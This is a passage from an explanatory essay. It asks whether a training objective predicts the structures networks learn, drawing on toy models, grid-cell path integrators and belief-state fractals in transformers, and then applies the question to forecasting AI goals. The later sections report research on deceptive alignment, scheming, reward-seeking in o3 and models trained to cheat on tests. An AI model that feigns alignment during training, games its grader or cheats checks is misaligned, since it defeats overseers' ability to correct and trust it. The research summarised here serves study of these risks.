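The strongest evidence that an objective causes a structure comes from changing only the objective, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did when they replaced squared error with fourth-power error. Such evidence supports the weak use that Potochnik defends, even without a derived optimum. The strong use also requires a derived optimum that numerically matches the individual runs, including runs from very different starting weights.

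Training reduces the loss, but a low loss does not show that a particular structure is the best one. Neural collapse looked optimal in deep models until Súkeník and colleagues constructed a better solution. Replacing the objective or a constraint after such a failure is legitimate only with independent evidence for the change, as there was for the small dung flies.

The digger wasps also show why one successful model may not generalise, since the model fitted the species in New Hampshire but not in Michigan. Similarly, training may reach a derived optimum at one width, sparsity or step size but not at another. Counting successes across toy models would not settle how often training finds the optimum in general, because researchers chose many of these models for being simple enough to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar difficulty with Orzack and Sober's proposed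 collection of studies, since someone has to decide which species and populations to include.

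## What a mismatch shows about the objective, the constraints or the training

When a trained network differs from a derived optimum, the cause may be the derivation, the objective, the constraints or the training. In a toy network, a researcher can often find out which by changing one at a time.

### What has to be fixed first

An optimum exists only relative to a specification. The table lists what a researcher has to fix, with a case where each item mattered:

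| Item | Case |
|---|---|
| loss | Fifty neurons compute one function each under squared error, but share 100 functions under fourth-power error. |
| data distribution | A hexagon is the best arrangement of six features when they are very rare, and a pentagon when they are somewhat more common. |
| weight penalty | For quadratic neurons, using five frequencies costs less than using all 56 under ordinary weight decay, but more under the matched norm. |
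| architecture and width | Skip connections bring the optimum of a very deep classifier back towards neural collapse. |
| candidate set | Deep collapse looked optimal until researchers considered solutions of lower rank. |
| training time | A linear autoencoder soon finds the right space, but takes much longer to line up its hidden units. |

The loss, data, penalty and architecture define the optimum. The candidate set only limits which solutions the analyst can find, and training time affects how close a run should get to the optimum.

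### Six causes and how to separate them

| Cause of the mismatch | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| error or omission in the derivation | compare both solutions on the same objective | the trained network scores better |
| several solutions with equal loss | compare both solutions on the same objective | the scores agree although the structures differ |
| wrong objective | vary the penalty or another term of the objective | the mismatch changes with the term |
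| missing constraint | build the derived solution in the real architecture, or widen the network | no allowed weights produce it, or extra width removes the mismatch |
| local minimum | start training at the derived optimum | the run stays there, at a lower objective than ordinary runs |
| unfinished training | train much longer | the objective keeps falling and the mismatch shrinks |

Comparing the predicted solution's loss with the trained network's should come first, because it is the easiest test and rules out the most explanations. Both losses must be computed on the same data with the same penalty. If the trained network's loss is lower, the analyst may have made a mistake, left out a candidate solution, or imposed a restriction that the network did not have, such as zero biases.

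If the trained network scores worse than the predicted solution, four possible causes remain. One is that the prediction used the wrong objective, in which case the gap depends on the missing term. In the four-weight autoencoder, weight decay of strength 1 raises the loss on the data by 0.25. Halving the weight decay reduces this gap to 0.06, and removing it closes the gap. A run stuck at the anti-diagonal saddle would keep most of its gap of 3 even without weight decay.

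When all the runs stop above the predicted loss, the cause may be a missing constraint or a local minimum that nearly every run falls into. Building the derived solution by hand can distinguish the two, but running more seeds cannot, because both causes produce the same result. Widening the network is easier but less conclusive, because width also affects which solution training finds, as it did in deep classifiers.

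A long plateau can look like a local minimum. To tell them apart, a researcher can train longer or check whether the loss curves downwards in some direction, which would make the point a saddle. Tracking the learned structure also helps, because it can keep changing while the loss barely changes.

### A transformer that stayed at ridge regression

We can apply these tests to the transformers that Turnbull and Simon trained on in-context regression. These transformers memorised an ordinary pool of 256 rules but stayed near ridge regression when the 256 rules had no kurtosis.

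The derivation is correct, because the pool-based predictor is Bayes-optimal for either pool and has a lower loss than ridge. A missing constraint is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because the same architecture memorised a different pool with the same number of rules. A weight penalty could explain it only if memorising the pool where the mismatch occurred requires much larger weights, which a run without the penalty would test.

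That leaves a local minimum or unfinished training. Turnbull and Simon's theory suggests unfinished training, because a learner that picks up simple terms first has to learn even more complex terms when the kurtosis is zero. To test this, one could take the network that memorised the ordinary pool and continue training it while slowly moving the rules to their new positions. If it ended with a lower loss than the ridge-like network, that would show that the architecture can represent the better solution. Training the ridge-like network ten times longer would then show whether it reaches that solution on its own.

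The capacity argument doesn't apply to the largest pools in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. None of their networks memorised that many rules, so a missing constraint is still a plausible explanation for the mismatch there.

### Grid cells and the task of navigation

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain. Each one fires at many places as the animal moves around a room, and these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Place cells, in a connected brain region, usually fire at one or a few places. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells are used for path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

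Several groups trained recurrent networks, which carry their activity from one time step to the next, to do path integration. The network receives a velocity at each step and has to report its position, often as the activity of simulated place cells. Some hidden units then developed lattices. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, explain the lattices as an optimum. They consider a single hidden unit with firing map g, and minimise

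‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1

where P contains the target activity of the place cells at every location, and σ penalises negative firing.

Without σ, this is the linear autoencoder with one hidden unit, so the best map is the strongest principal component of the place cells' activity. If the place cells cover the room evenly, the components are approximately plane waves, which look like stripes across the room. Sorscher and colleagues use centre-surround targets, where each place cell is active near its centre and suppressed in a ring around it. Stripes of one width are then strongest, whatever their direction, and all combinations of them are equally accurate.

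The penalty on negative firing breaks the tie in favor of the hexagonal pattern, which goes half as far below zero, relative to its peaks, as the square pattern does. Three sets of stripes at 60 degrees to each other can add up to a hexagonal pattern with peaks of 3 and troughs no deeper than −1.5. Two perpendicular sets give a square pattern with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2.

In the networks trained by Sorscher and colleagues, ReLU units, whose activity cannot be negative, had more hexagonal maps than units without that restriction at every strength of weight decay. Networks with either kind of unit could learn to path integrate accurately in the training arena. Disabling the most grid-like units harmed navigation much more than disabling the least grid-like ones, so the grids do have a function in these networks.

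### How seldom the grids appear

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained over 11,000 networks with different architectures, nonlinearities, optimisers, seeds and targets. They counted a network as navigating well if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Most networks navigated well, but few met the grid-cell criterion.

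This share depends on which settings went into the sweep, so it can't be read as the success rate of any one objective. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those known to give grids, which should have raised the share. Their comparison of targets is more informative. Networks trained to report coordinates, or place cells shaped like simple Gaussian bumps, learned to navigate without forming grids. Grids depended on a particular centre-surround target, a difference of softmaxes. Earlier papers had described their target as a difference of Gaussians with equal amplitudes, but their code used the softmax version. The target they described produced no grids.

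The theory also gives a narrow range of Gaussian centre-surround targets that should produce lattices. No lattices formed outside that range, as predicted, but most networks inside it scored no better than smoothed random noise. In a dense search of 1,086 runs, one run did better than the softmax networks, but two runs with the same settings and different seeds did poorly.

Sorscher's group replied in 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), the group treated the criticism as a charge of hidden fine-tuning and maintained that the theory already covered the new results. They also said that grids were robust to the target's width, and provided code in which Gaussian targets do give lattices.

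Schaeffer and colleagues answer that they object to the choice of target, not to tuning as such. The reply had tested widths from 11 to 13 cm. When they tested widths from 8 to 20 cm, grids appeared and disappeared, even after they raised the number of hidden units from 1,024 to 4,096, as in Sorscher's group's work. The new code used a more complex architecture with heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and produced square lattices. Without dropout the lattices vanished, but the networks still navigated well.

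They also found both square and hexagonal lattices in the same ReLU networks, although under the theory non-negative firing favours hexagons. They trained the networks 20 times longer than Sorscher's group did, so unfinished training is an unlikely cause.

### What the grid-cell mismatch supports

The main mismatch comes from naming the wrong objective. The formula that Sorscher and colleagues minimise does not include velocity. In their experiments, a feedforward network that receives no velocity input and does no path integration develops the same lattices from the same targets. They also say that the existence of grid cells does not by itself imply path integration. The derived solution is therefore optimal for reproducing certain place cells with non-negative units. Networks with and without grids can perform path integration equally well.

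The dispute is partly about emphasis. Sorscher and colleagues (2023) name centre-surround targets as an essential condition in their short summary and discussion, but in the abstract they mention only simple, biologically plausible constraints on networks trained to path integrate.

The failures inside the predicted range need another explanation. The formula describes a single unit without recurrent connections, so it may leave out a constraint. The networks may also have stopped at local minima, or other solutions may achieve the same loss as grids. Position error can't distinguish these explanations, because the networks minimised the mismatch between their outputs and the place-cell targets. One could compare that loss between the run with good grids and its two unsuccessful sibling runs. A higher loss in the sibling runs would suggest that they stopped at local minima, and an equal loss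 would suggest that other solutions do as well as grids.

The networks can explain grid cells in the brain only if independent evidence supports the target they were trained on. Real place cells have firing fields of varying width, and many fire in several places. Schaeffer and colleagues note that they also lack the suppressed ring. Networks trained on similarly varied targets still navigated but formed no grids. Grid cells in the brain also come in groups, with spacings that grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 from one group to the next. Each network developed only one spacing, set by the target width the programmer chose. A separate test in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) suggests that biological grid cells have a different origin from those in trained networks.

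### Beliefs about a hidden process

In a dispute about transformers, by contrast, the researchers who found a mismatch proposed a constraint that led to further predictions. The data come from a hidden Markov process, a random system that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each move. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer has to track a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

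The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. The new state then emits its own letter with probability 0.6 and each of the other letters with probability 0.2. After a single A, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Before the next token, the probability of the first state falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48. If the next token is also A, the probability rises to 0.73 by Bayes' theorem.

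Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained on such data would contain this shape. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional final activations to the beliefs and recovered the fractal. The fractal became clearer during training and also appeared for inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

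### A different fractal after attention

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines the activations of transformers with one attention layer followed by one layer of neurons. The final activations had the predicted shape, but the activations between the two layers formed a different fractal.

They attribute the difference to the architecture. Exact updating is recursive, since each new belief depends on the previous one. A single attention layer instead processes all the tokens in parallel and adds up a separate contribution from each. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore start from the average belief π and add one correction per token, equal to the change in belief that this token alone would justify:

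constrained belief = π + Σ (belief given only token s − π)

For Mess3, the correction from a token n steps back shrinks by the factor (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. In the version above, x is 0.15 and the factor is 0.55 per step. This gives:

| Tokens seen | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 |
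| A, B | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.81, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.87, 0.06, 0.06 |

The constrained belief changes too much when a token repeats because it counts overlapping evidence more than once. If each state emitted its own letter with probability 0.85, two As would give the first state a value of 1.13, which is too high to be a probability. The layer of neurons after attention has to correct these constrained beliefs to match the exact ones.

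The formula matches the activations well when that emission probability is between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside this range. It also accounts for the attention weights, which decay by the predicted factor and hardly depend on which tokens appear. Each token's contributions point towards its own corner of a triangle, and their lengths vary with the attention weights as predicted, except at the first two positions.

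A more demanding prediction is that processes that seldom stay in the same state require more than one attention head. If x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token one step back is evidence against its own state and a token two steps back is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce these alternating signs. Two heads can, if their outputs point in opposite directions and they attend to alternating distances. Networks with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions, and a second head restored the predicted solution.

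This is strong evidence for a missing constraint, but the formula was not derived as an optimum. For two tokens and the settings in the table, the sum of separate terms that estimates the hidden state with the least squared error weights the newer token 4 percent less than the formula does and the older one 15 percent less. The loss doesn't directly score the activations after attention, because the neurons can still correct them. Piotrowski and colleagues leave open why gradient descent settles on this circuit.

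The formula also fails to describe some processes. In the Random-Random-XOR process, two random bits precede a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. No single bit carries information about any later bit, so adding a separate correction for each bit would leave every prediction at 50 percent. A transformer has to combine the bits in some other way.

### Training a hundred times longer

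In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) tested whether small differences in the final activations come from unfinished training by training sixteen transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as many as Shai and colleagues used. Both the prediction loss and the error in the represented beliefs kept falling, roughly as a power of the number of steps.

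In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the belief error stopped falling, rose again and then seemed to level off. If the network had simply been approaching the exact beliefs, the error should have kept falling.

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training was moving the network towards a representation close to the exact beliefs, because a finite transformer cannot express them exactly. If a number climbs from 0 towards 1 and the ideal value is 0.9, its distance from the ideal falls to zero, then grows and levels off at 0.1. The transformer's error could fall and then rise for the same reason.

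This explanation was proposed after the error began to rise at about 50 million steps, but before the plateau, which it correctly predicted. But a simple version of the model did not fit the measured curve, and only one network was trained for this long. The result favours a missing constraint over unfinished training, but does not establish what the final representation is.

### When a revision is legitimate

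A researcher can always find an objective that makes a trained network optimal. For example, the distance from the network's final weights is zero for that network and positive for any other. An objective chosen this way would fit any result, so it explains nothing. Less extreme revisions have the same weakness if the researcher keeps changing the objective or the constraints until the optimum matches the network, which is what Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of doing.

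A revision is legitimate if it predicts something the researcher did not use to choose it. The prediction can be about a different measurement, a new dataset or a changed architecture, as long as it could have failed.

By this rule, the results of Piotrowski and colleagues do not all count equally. The decay of the attention weights is weak support for their formula, because they had already seen it and it was one of their reasons for adopting the formula. The need for a second head is much better support, because it follows from the sign of 1 − 3x and concerns networks that behave differently from the ones that suggested the formula. The plateau that Farrugia-Roberts predicted also counts, though a plateau is a less specific prediction than a curve.

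The centre-surround target is a less successful revision. As an account of trained networks, the theory correctly excluded Gaussian targets outside a certain range, but most targets inside the range failed too. The spacing of the grids cannot count as a prediction because the programmer set it through the target. To account for the brain, the revision would need place cells with the assumed shape, or several groups of grid cells with realistic spacings.

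The mixing term in the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions passes easily, because removing the term also removed the network's advantage.

### Why a match needs a baseline

A match deserves as much scrutiny as a mismatch, because some structures appear even when the objective does nothing to produce them. Both sides in the grid-cell dispute compare lattices with smoothed random noise. Sorscher and colleagues used this comparison to challenge results from an earlier network, whose units were no more grid-like than the noise. Schaeffer and colleagues later used it to challenge results from many networks trained on centre-surround targets.

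The same caution applies to predicting the activity of real neurons. The networks of Sorscher and colleagues predicted recordings from one animal almost as well as recordings from another animal did, and much better than perfect hexagonal grids did. But random maps with the same averages and correlations as the recordings predicted the activity about as well as the networks did, so good predictions are not evidence that a network shares any structure with the brain beyond those averages and correlations.

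Fitting beliefs to activations carries a similar risk. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes. In one model, they fitted a linear map from 4,096 activations to the beliefs at 1,000 positions. A map with more adjustable numbers than positions can usually fit even shuffled beliefs perfectly, so only its accuracy at other positions is informative. The maps explained 83 to 99 percent of the variance in beliefs at those other positions when fitted to the best layer, whereas maps fitted to shuffled or random beliefs failed.

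A baseline should also include the simplest rival explanation, which is that the network represents only next-token probabilities. In Mess3, these probabilities and the belief state determine each other through a linear formula, so such a network would show the same fractal. Balcells and colleagues confirmed that Mess3 cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations, and designed three other families of processes that can. The Random-Random-XOR process can also be used, because different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. In the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on it, distances between the represented points matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). They found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

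### Why a match needs a search for better solutions

A derived solution may not be optimal even if trained networks reach it and it beats every baseline, as deep collapse showed. Researchers should try to beat it with solutions from other architectures, low-rank constructions, unusual starting weights and direct optimisation. They should also check whether several solutions tie for the lowest loss. If only some of those solutions have a given structure, the loss alone can't explain why networks learn it.

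A transformer can predict the Random-Random-XOR process optimally in more than one way. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction requires the network to retain the information in the belief state, but not to represent it linearly. The linear representation in trained transformers must therefore come partly from the way they learn.

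## Can the goals a system learns be predicted from its objective?

Some researchers use optimality to predict what an advanced AI system will try to achieve, which is harder to observe than a polygon or a wave. They ask which goals would earn the best score in training and expect training to produce a system with one of those goals.

Most of these forecasts concern reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program scores each attempt at a task with a number called the reward, and updates the weights so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In its simplest form, the argument has three steps:

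1. Training moves the policy towards higher reward.
2. A system with a certain goal would earn the highest reward.
3. A system with enough training will therefore probably have that goal.

The second step derives an optimum. The third assumes that training reaches it and that no other goal earns the same reward.

### From the best policy to a goal

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider learned systems that search for actions which score well on an objective of their own. To explain why training might favour such systems, they imagine an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply P bits of optimisation. Building a system that does x bits of search in every situation uses up f(x) of them, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

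(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P = 100 and f(x) = x². With two situations, the best amount of search is x = 1, which raises the total only from 50 to 50.5. With ten, it is x = 5, which raises the total from 10 to 12.5, so search helps more in varied environments. The paper assumes that training selects the best x, and acknowledges that the model contains many questionable simplifications. It also notes that training by small steps finds an algorithm only if the score rises along almost the whole path to it.

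Even if a system learns to search, the reward may not determine what it searches for. In one of the paper's examples, a robot wants to reach corner B of a grid, but its trainers reward corner A. The robot makes five trips, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first trip, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times, and it scores the same in training as a robot that wants to reach A.

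Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires a system that cares about what happens after its weights change, knows roughly which behavior training rewards, and expects the threat of modification to end. The example shows that deception is the best plan for a robot that meets these conditions, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a robot.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to the assumption that reward becomes the system's goal. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that computation need not refer to reward. A cleaning robot can learn to grab rubbish whenever it sees some, without any concept of reward. Similarly, a linear autoencoder minimises its reconstruction error without computing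 it.

Turner later limited the essay's claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. According to *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is a program that chooses between plans by comparing their predicted rewards. Since 2022, Turner has also come to consider reward optimisation more likely, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

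### How the seven cases score

The toy networks show how often the step from "optimal" to "learned" works when researchers can check it:

| Case | Optimum proved? | Predicted before training? | Typical runs reach it? | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature storage | no, only compared with other candidates or approximated | partly | nearly, by loss | candidate set, weight decay |
| feature geometry | no | partly | seldom, for the hexagon on very sparse data | how often features are active, and their values |
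| computation in superposition | no, only constructions | no | unknown | the loss and the target function |
| modular addition | yes, for quadratic neurons and all pairs | no, the waves came first | yes, in runs that met the conditions | weight penalty |
| group multiplication | yes, for some groups | no | yes, in runs that met the conditions | width, type of neuron, penalty |
| class geometry | yes with one weight matrix, not for deep ReLU models with many classes | no, collapse came first | yes with one matrix; otherwise it depends on the settings | depth, skip connections |
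| in-context regression | yes, among all functions | yes | yes with small pools, no with large ones | unsettled, perhaps what the network can compute |

In most rows, researchers saw at least part of the structure before they had a theory of it, so the match was not a forecast. Only the in-context regression row has a proved optimum that researchers knew beforehand, and trained networks stop matching it once the pool of rules is large.

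These rows can't be averaged into a success rate, because solvable problems tend to involve small networks, known objectives and a lot of symmetry, such as equally important features. Symmetry simplifies the mathematics but also creates ties between solutions that a less regular problem might not have. This selection could make training look either more or less predictable than it is in large systems.

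The evidence supports predicting structure when the objective has a single best solution and gradient descent leads to it, as in the linear autoencoder. It is much weaker when several solutions perform about equally well, as when features came to share neurons by chance, or when the outcome depends on the path training takes, as with the pentagons. Predictions about a system's goals usually face both problems.

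### Goals that earn the same reward

Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is "reach a door" or "reach something red", and that the two goals lead to different behavior only when it meets a blue door.

More informative data may not be enough to determine which goal a system learns. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that the lamp matters, not the button. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants light both press as often as they can, so the reward does not favour either.

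Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in 2022. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to make the agent seek it rather than memorise the exceptions, even though always running right would have lost the reward in at most that share of levels.

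The remedy works for coins because a level can place the coin away from the right-hand end. It may fail for a system that pursues the approval of its grader, the program or model that assigns the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such a system earns a high reward on any new training example if it correctly anticipates what the grader will reward. Adding examples therefore doesn't distinguish this goal from the intended one.

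Researchers also disagree about what a goal is. They can identify a hexagon from a network's weights, but they have no agreed procedure for identifying a goal that way. Belrose and Pope regard goals as a way to categorise patterns of behaviour, and reject the idea of a separate "goal slot" inside the system. But a purely behavioural definition can become empty, because any policy is optimal for some goal, just as any trained network is optimal for some objective.

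### Counting the possible goals

When many goals would score equally well in training, one way to predict which kind a system will learn is to count them. Belrose and Pope quote such an argument from a 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, on whether training will produce schemers, systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while other systems need fairly specific goals to score well. So there are "more" schemers, and other things equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the possibility of a schemer gets substantial weight unless something rules it out, because there are many ways to become one.

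Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function chosen at random from those that fit the training data would get a new problem right about one time in 19,999. The trained network does generalise, so training doesn't pick uniformly from the functions that fit.

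They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming does not justify such a low figure, which needs its own evidence. They briefly offer some, for example that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that we should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count can predict that networks generalise while still implying that most goals they could learn are unwanted. One commenter adds that counting and simplicity are the same argument, since a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that spells out helpfulness. Counting settings answers the objection that counting rules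 out generalisation, but it gives no probability of scheming until someone can do the count for a real network.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a middle position, treating counting as only weak evidence because the share of dangerous goals depends on how one describes the space of possible systems. It illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

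A commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare in almost any such space. The author replies that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs. We therefore can't infer much from a trait's rarity without knowing the selection process.

Chen and colleagues calculated the free energy of a six-feature network by counting over its weights. The calculation correctly predicted which polygon a Bayesian learner would choose, but not where gradient descent stopped, so even a correct count may not predict the result of ordinary training.

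### Three kinds of motive that fit equally well

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motives would cause their own selection. They follow a motive's effects from the actions it favours, through the reward, to its influence on the system after training. In the simplest version of their model, three kinds tie for first place:

- Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something else that closely determines which motives training strengthens.
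- Schemers pursue something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives that together earn the highest reward.

If the reward is flawed, a system with the motives its developers intend earns less than one that does whatever is rewarded. For example, if some of the tests for a coding task are wrong, a system that passes only the correct tests earns less than one that passes them all.

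Since all three kinds behave alike in training, we can't predict from selection alone which will appear. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add "implicit priors", their term for everything else that makes a motive more or less likely, including simplicity, speed and habits from earlier training on text. They compare the result to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis that fits the data slightly worse can still end up more probable if it was much more probable beforehand. They expect that even dangerously capable systems won't behave optimally, because training won't have optimised their behaviour hard enough.

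This claim is more defensible than the three-step argument, but much of the forecast still depends on priors that nobody has measured. For this reason, one commenter thinks research on the priors would be more useful. The authors also say that their model won't help much if training is strongly path-dependent. For example, if training penalises a system early on for a crude form of cheating, the system might never try a subtler form that would be rewarded.

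In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen names two more factors that the model omits. A system might change its motives by reflecting on them, and this reflection could be the dominant influence on its motives. Motives could also spread between AI systems after training, much as culture spreads among people.

### When the starting policy decides

A simple model from the research group Geodesic, in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, shows how a tie between motives can resolve itself. Each attempt follows one of three patterns of thought: an ineffective one, an aligned one and a misaligned one. The aligned and misaligned patterns earn the same reward in training but act differently in new situations. At each step, training strengthens a pattern in proportion to

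probability of the pattern × (its reward − average reward)

The second factor is the same for both successful patterns, so whichever starts out more common increases its lead. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the ineffective pattern always fails, and the other two always succeed. If 6 percent of attempts start out aligned, 4 percent misaligned and the rest ineffective, the split between aligned and misaligned attempts goes from 60:40 to about 92:8 by the time 99 percent of attempts succeed. If the two starting shares had been swapped, the final split would have been about 8:92, and the success rate would have been the same throughout.

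If one pattern scores even slightly higher than the others, the full-gradient version of this model always converges to it eventually. A run with few steps or small samples can still stop at a worse pattern. Geodesic stresses that these results do not prove that language models behave the same way.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested actual language models, though very small ones, on a game with a known best policy. A key usually opens a chest, but it fails by chance one time in five. In a few games, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If 5 percent of locks have changed, the probability of a changed lock is 21 percent after the key fails once and 57 percent after it fails twice, and the best policy is to switch to the hammer after the second failure.

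Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer with roughly these probabilities because they had learned from games played that way. Reinforcement learning made them choose it less often after one failure and more often after two, as the best policy requires. It closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the starting models and the best policy.

The result changed when the researchers made timely switching rare in the games the models first learned from. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned to for all nine, and 19 learned to for some. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions, all 90 runs failed, and training made the switch even rarer.

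The starting model's behaviour predicted these outcomes. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing from the group if they all fail. The researchers therefore counted the groups in which at least one attempt was likely to win with the hammer. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of success. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

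All these runs had the same optimal policy, so knowing it was not enough to predict what a run would learn. Predicting reward-seeking or scheming would likewise require knowing how often the motive influences behaviour at the start and how often it then succeeds. But a model that never acts on a motive in one situation can still learn to do so from other situations. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit elsewhere.

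### Measuring what a language model pursues

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, offer more direct evidence about large models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour. To measure this, they train two copies of a model, one on each of two sets of invented documents. One set implies that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implies the reverse. Both copies are then given a task they can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

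The researchers applied the test to saved copies from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training:

| Copy of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

On 14 coding evaluations, beliefs about the grader also tended to become more influential during training. The influence of beliefs about other authorities changed comparatively little, so the trend is probably not only because later copies absorbed the documents better.

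The direction of this change fits the forecast that training on reward produces reward-seeking. However, the change was observed in one training run, and its strength varied between evaluations. The test also can't distinguish fitness-seekers, which value reward for its own sake, from schemers, which seek it to protect another goal.

Imperfect rewards seem to strengthen the tendency. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 experiments in which training on open cheating made models misbehave on unrelated prompts. Training instructions that permit the cheating partly prevent this. What a model learns therefore depends on the instructions used in training as well as on which actions earn the reward.

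### Do toy results matter for large systems?

*Physics of RL* (2026) argues that toy models can help predict which goals a system learns. Its model compares reasoning about reward with skills that are specific to each task. If reasoning about reward gives an early advantage and transfers well between tasks, training on more varied tasks lets it become dominant even when it starts out less likely. The author doesn't trust the model's details, but hopes that a few measurable quantities govern training and most details have little effect, as in the physics of large systems. Commercial training runs are too complicated to check each assumption separately, so on this view research should start with small models.

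The opposing view is that large systems differ from toy models in the ways that matter most for goals. The seven toy cases mostly involve networks that start from random weights and have no concept of being trained, whereas o3 could reason about its grader. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that the motives of advanced systems may form in ways too complex for any model like theirs to capture, especially if other AI systems do much to shape them.

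The two views conflict less over negative results. A single network that misses a proved optimum refutes the general rule that training produces whatever scores best, and in-context regression with a large pool is such a case if the network can implement the best predictor. But estimating how likely a large model is to have a particular motive requires quantities that the toy cases don't contain, such as how often the model already reasons about its grader. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring such quantities in small language models and then checking whether the equations predict when reward-seeking takes over, but it does not run the experiment.
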